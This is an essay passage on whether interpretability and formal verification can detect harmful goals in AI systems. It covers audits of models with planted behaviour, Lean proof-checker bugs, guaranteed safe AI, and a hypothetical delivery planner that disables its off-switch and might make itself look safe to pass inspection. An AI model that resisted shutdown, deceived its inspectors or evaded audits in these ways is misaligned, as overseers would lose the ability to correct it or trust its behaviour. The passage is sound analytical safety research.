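Karvonen and colleagues suggest why planted behaviour is easier to find. If a model has been trained to guard a secret word, that word may stand out in its activations during a conversation about something else. The causes of natural behaviour are usually in the conversation already, so nothing looks out of place. A goal that arose in training might stand out as the secret word does if it were present in the activations whatever the topic, but it might not if it consisted of many small tendencies that particular situations bring out, like the mouse's interest in nearby cheese.

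*The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the training method used to plant a behaviour in a model strongly affects how easily tools can read the result. *How to train your model organism* (2026) audited 163 models with planted biases, and one internal tool revealed less about gender bias in the models that kept more of their original conversational quality. If that holds more widely, planting methods that reduce conversational quality could make the tools look better than they are.

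Interpretability tools are improving unevenly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, let the autoencoder read many layers at once and rewarded it for true statements. These changes improved most of their test results but did not help show whether a misleading hint had caused a model's wrong answer. They think activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise. That would seriously limit the search for goals, because whether a system has a goal depends largely on what it would do if circumstances changed.

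### How far to rely on the tools

The hopes for these tools rest on a simple argument:

1. A deceptive model can behave well whenever someone tests it.
2. Faking its internal activity would be much harder than faking its answers.
3. So tools that read this activity could catch harmful goals that tests miss.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that if developers could look inside a model, they might be able to systematically block all the tricks that get past its safeguards. At present, developers discover a new trick only when somebody finds one that works.

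Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, used to accept the argument that detecting deception requires interpretability because tests are not reliable enough. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* (2025), he objects that this argument holds tests to a high standard and assumes that interpretability can meet it. Networks store many concepts in overlapping patterns, and the best tools for separating them make errors. It is also very hard to prove that a model is not deceptive, since an auditor who finds no sign of deception may have missed it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that the field's methods need conceptual and practical improvements before they can deliver many of the expected benefits.

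One commenter on Nanda's essay defended the second step by arguing that AI companies work much harder on a model's friendly persona than researchers do on their experimental models, so commercial models may be much better at saying nice things. The advantage of reading activations over reading answers could therefore be larger for commercial models than for experimental ones. This is plausible, but *AuditBench* gives some reason for doubt. Its models were trained to hide their behaviour only in what they said, yet the internal tools stopped helping when that training was more effective.

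The evidence so far supports the sceptics' doubts about reliability. No tool has come close to finding planted goals every time, and the one careful test on natural behaviour found no benefit. But Nanda would keep the tools because he thinks they can still make deception harder and riskier for a model, as long as they tend to fail in different cases from other methods.

Suppose that behavioural tests miss 20 per cent of models with harmful goals, and that an internal tool misses 60 per cent. If their failures are independent, the share that escapes both is:

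0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

A tool that fails more often than it succeeds would then cut the share of models missed from 20 per cent to 12 per cent. If it failed on every model the tests had missed, the share would stay at 20 per cent and the tool would only add false alarms.

Two leading research teams have changed course in line with this view. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda explains why his team gave up trying to reverse-engineer whole networks in favour of work it can check on today's models. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says that Anthropic's team now concentrates on detecting misbehaviour that models don't put into words and on tracing its causes. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve much harder problems than its predecessors without writing out its reasoning, so people can check less of that reasoning by reading what it writes.

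## Whether complete understanding would remove the concern

Today's interpretability tools leave most of a trained network unexplained. But suppose people did understand a system completely. It would be natural to think that they no longer had to worry about instrumental convergence:

1. We understand the system completely.
2. So we can tell whether it will pursue harmful means.
3. If it will, we can change it or decide not to use it.
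4. So no concern remains.

This is a better argument than saying that a predictable system is a safe one, because it includes doing something about the prediction.

### The delivery planner

Imagine a program that plans deliveries for a fleet of vans. Its owners have read and understood every line of its code. It always picks the plan with the highest expected number of deliveries. If nobody stops it, it will make 100. There is a 10 per cent chance that an operator will stop it at the outset, and then it will make none. It could also begin by disabling its off-switch, which would take as long as two deliveries:

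Leave the switch alone: 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 90

Disable the switch: 100 − 2 = 98

The owners can predict that the planner will disable the switch. Their knowledge changes neither number, so the planner does what it would have done if nobody had read its code.

But the owners can use what they know to change the planner's choice. If they put the switch in a locked room, so that disabling it means 12 fewer deliveries, that plan is worth only 88 and the planner leaves the switch alone. Because they understand the code, they know that any loss of more than 10 deliveries is enough. They could also disconnect the planner from the switch, which removes the option.

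The owners still need to know about the building, because the cost may fall back to 2 if a cleaner leaves the room unlocked. They can learn from the code what the planner would do then, but not whether a cleaner will leave the room unlocked.

### Having the code and knowing what it will do

The planner is easy to analyse because it compares only two plans. With a more complicated program, people can have all the code and still not know whether it will ever disable the switch.

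Yampolskiy cites Rice's theorem as one reason why software is hard to verify. The theorem concerns properties of what a program does, rather than how somebody wrote it. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no single procedure can take any program and always say correctly whether it has the property. For the off-switch, the proof goes like this:

1. Suppose a checker could say of every program whether it will ever disable the switch.
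2. Take any program P that has nothing to do with the switch. Write a new program that runs P and disables the switch when P finishes.
3. The new program disables the switch only if P finishes, so the checker could tell us whether P finishes or runs forever.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can tell us this for every program, so the checker can't exist.

The theorem only rules out a method that works for every program. People can still prove things about a particular program, such as one that contains no instruction for operating the switch. They can also use a checker that sometimes answers "don't know", and refuse to run any program that gets this answer. Omohundro makes a similar point in the comments on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a post that criticises his work. He says people don't need to verify software in general, because they can design their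 own systems to be verifiable.

The theorem also doesn't apply if a program always stops within a fixed number of steps, since a checker could run it on every possible input. But this may take far too long. A program that reads 300 yes-or-no signals has 2^300 possible inputs, or about 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A proof can sometimes cover all inputs at once. The talk *Provably Safe AI* describes a neural network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool analyzed the network and wrote a Python program that used the same method. The researchers then proved that the program adds any two numbers correctly, including numbers that weren't in the training data. The speaker calls this a toy example.

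Someone may also have designed a system to defeat analysis. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model can contain a planted flaw that is cryptographically hard to detect without knowing what triggers it.

The argument therefore depends on what "complete understanding" means. If it means having the code and being able to explain every part, people could have it and still not know whether the system will do harm. If it means being able to answer every relevant question about the system's behaviour, they could tell, but then anyone who accepts the first premise is assuming that the difficult part is already done. That standard may also be too high for a system that plans better than people do, since they might know that it will protect itself without being able to foresee how.

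### Knowing about a harm and preventing it

The owners can prevent the planner from disabling its switch only if they find out in time that it will. If the analysis takes a week and they start the planner today, they will get the result after the planner has disabled the switch.

They also have to want to prevent it. Suppose a company expects to earn £10 million by running a system, and a perfect analysis gives the system a 1 per cent chance of doing £5 billion of damage. The company would go bankrupt after losing £200 million, so it can't lose more than that:

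Company's expected gain = 10 − (0.01 × 200) = £8 million

Expected damage = 0.01 × 5,000 = £50 million

The company understands the risk perfectly and still has a financial reason to go ahead. Dalrymple and colleagues worry that a related incentive will lead developers to skip expensive safety measures. They hope developers would pay much of the cost of their approach only once, because the same specifications and methods could be reused for each new system. That would make checking less expensive, but it wouldn't help when a company dislikes the result.

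Some people may even want an AI to cause harm. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and Omohundro mention an anonymous hacker who turned an open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity, a goal people could learn without looking inside the model.

Even careful owners can miss a harm because they never asked about it. They might prove that the planner will never touch its switch, and then find that it has blocked the door to the switch room with a van. In a more realistic example from a commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, a program sends a series of ordinary requests that happen to trigger an unknown bug in somebody else's database. To prove that this can't happen, its owners would need to describe every way ordinary requests could break something, anywhere on the internet.

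A rough substitute for "harm" may not be good enough, because a system could exploit it, as the agent with the bucket over its head exploited its reward. Dalrymple and colleagues expect AI to help, for example by finding cases where two proposed specifications conflict, but people would still have to decide which one was right. De Moura (2026) points out in *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* that the specification for a medical device or a voting system contains judgements about values as well as logic.

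### Proofs instead of trust

Tegmark and Omohundro want to avoid relying on anyone's good judgement after the specification is written. Their proposal works roughly like this:

1. People, with help from AI, write a specification of what a program must and mustn't do.
2. An AI system writes the program, together with a mathematical proof that it meets the specification. They call the result proof-carrying code.
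3. A simple checker goes through the proof.
4. Secure hardware refuses to run any program without a valid proof.

The AI system that writes the program can be far more intelligent than its users, and can even have harmful goals. Proofs are easy to check even when they are extremely hard to find, and Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker with only 300 lines of Python. However intelligent a system is, they write, "it can't do what's provably impossible". The delivery company could require a proof that no command from the planner ever reaches the switch. A valid proof would mean that the planner couldn't use its commands to disable the switch, however much doing so would serve its goals.

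They also argue that only a proof of safety is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if it is safe in some precisely defined way, a proof exists. If no proof exists, there must be some way to make the computer unsafe, and a capable adversary may find it. This is correct, but the shortest proof could be too long for anyone to find, so failing to find one doesn't show that the system is unsafe.

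Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people finally use will generally not be neural networks, which they acknowledge is a controversial view. They think networks are powerful because they are good at learning, and that ordinary code could run just as fast once somebody has extracted what the network learned. The network that learned to add is a small example. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk by the developer of a popular software-testing tool, the speaker says that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verification tools, and doubts that ordinary software can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves worry that a system may need human-level intelligence to turn its own knowledge into code, by which time it could be too late.

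Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, propose a broader approach that doesn't require anyone to understand the network. They call it guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world. A safety specification says which effects are acceptable. Assuming the world model is right, a verifier then proves that the system meets the specification or sets an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

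In the delivery company's case, the world model would describe vans, roads and pedestrians. The specification might say that a day's plan must have less than a one in a million chance of injuring anybody. The verifier would check each plan before any van moved. The guarantee would be just as good if the planner were a neural network that nobody could understand. So people may not need to understand a system completely to use it safely.

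### Modelling the physical world

The guarantee holds in the real world only to the extent that the world model is accurate. *Formal Verification is Overrated* objects that this just moves the problem, since people now have to show that the model is accurate. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a model of the world may be much easier to understand than the system acting in it, just as the rules of chess are far simpler than a program that plays chess well. If so, moving the problem is worthwhile, at least for systems whose surroundings are similarly orderly.

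Most systems operate in surroundings that aren't completely understood. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* describes the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. Engineers used formal verification to guarantee that certain kinds of bug wouldn't make the software fail, but this guarantee didn't cover the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly 20 per cent of the risk to software. By these figures, perfect software would only reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

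Proving safety is even harder in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to work only with a proof of safety. According to the post, predicting precisely what a new virus would do to someone would require simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

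A commenter on the post says this is unfair to Dalrymple and colleagues, who suggest narrower guarantees, such as a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. That defence is fair for the narrow guarantee, which could be very useful but wouldn't stop someone from making a new pathogen that isn't on the list. They also suggest verifying that the risk from any given sequence stays below a set limit, and the post's objection applies fully to that proposal.

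*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Ben Goertzel, who says that a proof based on today's physics could become irrelevant when physicists revise their theories. Omohundro answers that known physics already covers everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter replies that engineers rarely work up from fundamental physics, and instead use approximations checked by experiment. These approximations seem a much bigger problem than future revisions of physics, because a clever system might find conditions where one fails.

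Dalrymple and colleagues have several answers to people who think the world is too complex to model:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty. It could allow for everything a pedestrian might do, for example, and the verifier would then require a plan to be safe in every case.
- An AI system that can reliably carry out complicated plans must be able to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible.
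- Every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world. A world model at least states them openly.

The second answer is the weakest. A system needs only one harmful plan that works, so it could know enough to carry one out even if nobody could build a model good enough to rule out every such plan.

Uncertainty also builds up over time. Suppose the chance that the world model is wrong is at most ε at each step, and somebody has proved that the system is safe for *n* steps if the model is right. Then:

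Probability of staying safe ≥ (1 − ε)^n

If ε is 0.1 per cent, the guarantee is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. They would also monitor the system for signs that the world model is wrong and keep a simpler backup controller ready, since people can't simply switch off the controller of a moving car.

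### Progress in 2025 and 2026

For a long time, the main obstacle to proving software correct was the amount of expert work it took. AI is quickly removing that obstacle. De Moura, the chief architect of the programming language and proof checker Lean, describes how Claude rewrote zlib, a widely used data compression program, with little human guidance. Claude, which had no special training in proving theorems, then proved that compressing and decompressing any data smaller than a gigabyte returns the original. By September 2026, Anthropic had produced a complete 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean.

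*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a test of the new zlib. Claude attacked the program with more than 105 million automated trials and found no memory errors in the verified code. But a file of only 156 bytes could crash the program, because nobody had proved anything about the part that opens archives. The attack also uncovered a memory error in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses, which the proofs didn't cover either.

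The checker can be wrong too. In July 2026, Lean (2026) announced that a malicious program could make its checker accept a proof of any statement, including a false one. A separate checker didn't have this bug but had a different one, and a single false proof could exploit both. In September, Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presented a few lines of nonsense that Lean marked as correct. The lines used a function whose compiled code gave a different answer from its mathematical definition. The proof was accepted only because it relied on Lean's compiler as well as its core checker, which a user could have seen by listing the proof's assumptions.

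Lean's developers fixed these bugs quickly, and using several independent checkers makes such failures less likely. But the bugs still matter to Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, which has to work against an adversary looking for such bugs.

The British research agency ARIA runs Safeguarded AI, a large programme based on these ideas. According to *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), ARIA cancelled plans to develop its own specialised AI for the work because general models were improving so fast that it expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive anyway. In May 2026, the programme's new director, Ammann, wrote in *Safeguarded AI* that countries had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should be deployed only behind verified safeguards. The programme now concentrates on protecting society in other ways, starting with cybersecurity.

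Ammann also expects that as AI takes over finding proofs, trust will depend more and more on the specifications and assumptions that people give it. The zlib result fits this. "Decompression returns the original data" is a short, exact statement, but nobody has an equally exact statement of "this agent does no harm".

### When an agent knows that others understand it

The owners' knowledge didn't affect the delivery planner's reasons, because it didn't change how they treated the planner. Those reasons can change if the owners act differently because of what they know.

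Suppose the operators stop the planner 10 per cent of the time only because they are unsure what it will do. If an analysis predicts that it will leave the switch alone, and this reassures them enough that they stop it just 1 per cent of the time, leaving the switch alone is worth 99 deliveries and disabling it is worth 98, so the planner has a reason to leave it alone. If the analysis predicts that the planner will disable the switch, they may keep stopping it 10 per cent of the time, and it will then disable the switch. Either prediction could help make itself true, as a forecast of a bank's failure can.

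Now suppose the owners read each version of the planner before running it and reject any that would disable the switch. A rejected version makes no deliveries, while an approved one is expected to make 90. A planner that could rewrite itself before the inspection would therefore have a reason to become a version that leaves the switch working. The change would have to last, because once the planner was running, its old goal would again favour disabling the switch.

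An agent might solve this problem by making promise-keeping a final goal, as in Bostrom's example, and letting others verify the change. He thinks agents that can openly change their goals this way could use the ability to enforce deals with one another. Others have less reason to believe the same promise from an agent whose goals they cannot inspect.

Being open to inspection can also make power less attractive to an agent. Gallow notes that someone with more options than other people may cause resentment and competition, and can reasonably count this as a disadvantage. An agent that can't hide what it is gathering is more likely to face that resentment and competition.

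These effects depend on good inspection. If inspectors can be fooled, an agent that wants to pass has a reason to look safe without being safe. An agent that expects to escape its owners' control soon has little to gain from their trust. Openness can also make an agent's threats more believable, as when Omohundro's system adds a desire for revenge.

### When the argument succeeds

Complete understanding would remove the concern about a particular system if:

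- people could answer the questions that matter about its behaviour, and not just read its code
- those questions covered every serious harm, in all the situations the system might meet
- their model of the world and their methods of checking were accurate enough to rely on
- they had the answers before the system could do any harm or prevent them from changing it
- everyone able to run the system was willing to act on the answers, or had no choice.

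A noughts-and-crosses program on an isolated computer easily meets these conditions. The delivery planner could meet them if it only sent routes to human drivers, who could refuse any that looked wrong. If it could also send emails and spend the company's money, its owners would have to consider everyone it could write to and everything it could buy, even if they understood every line of its code.
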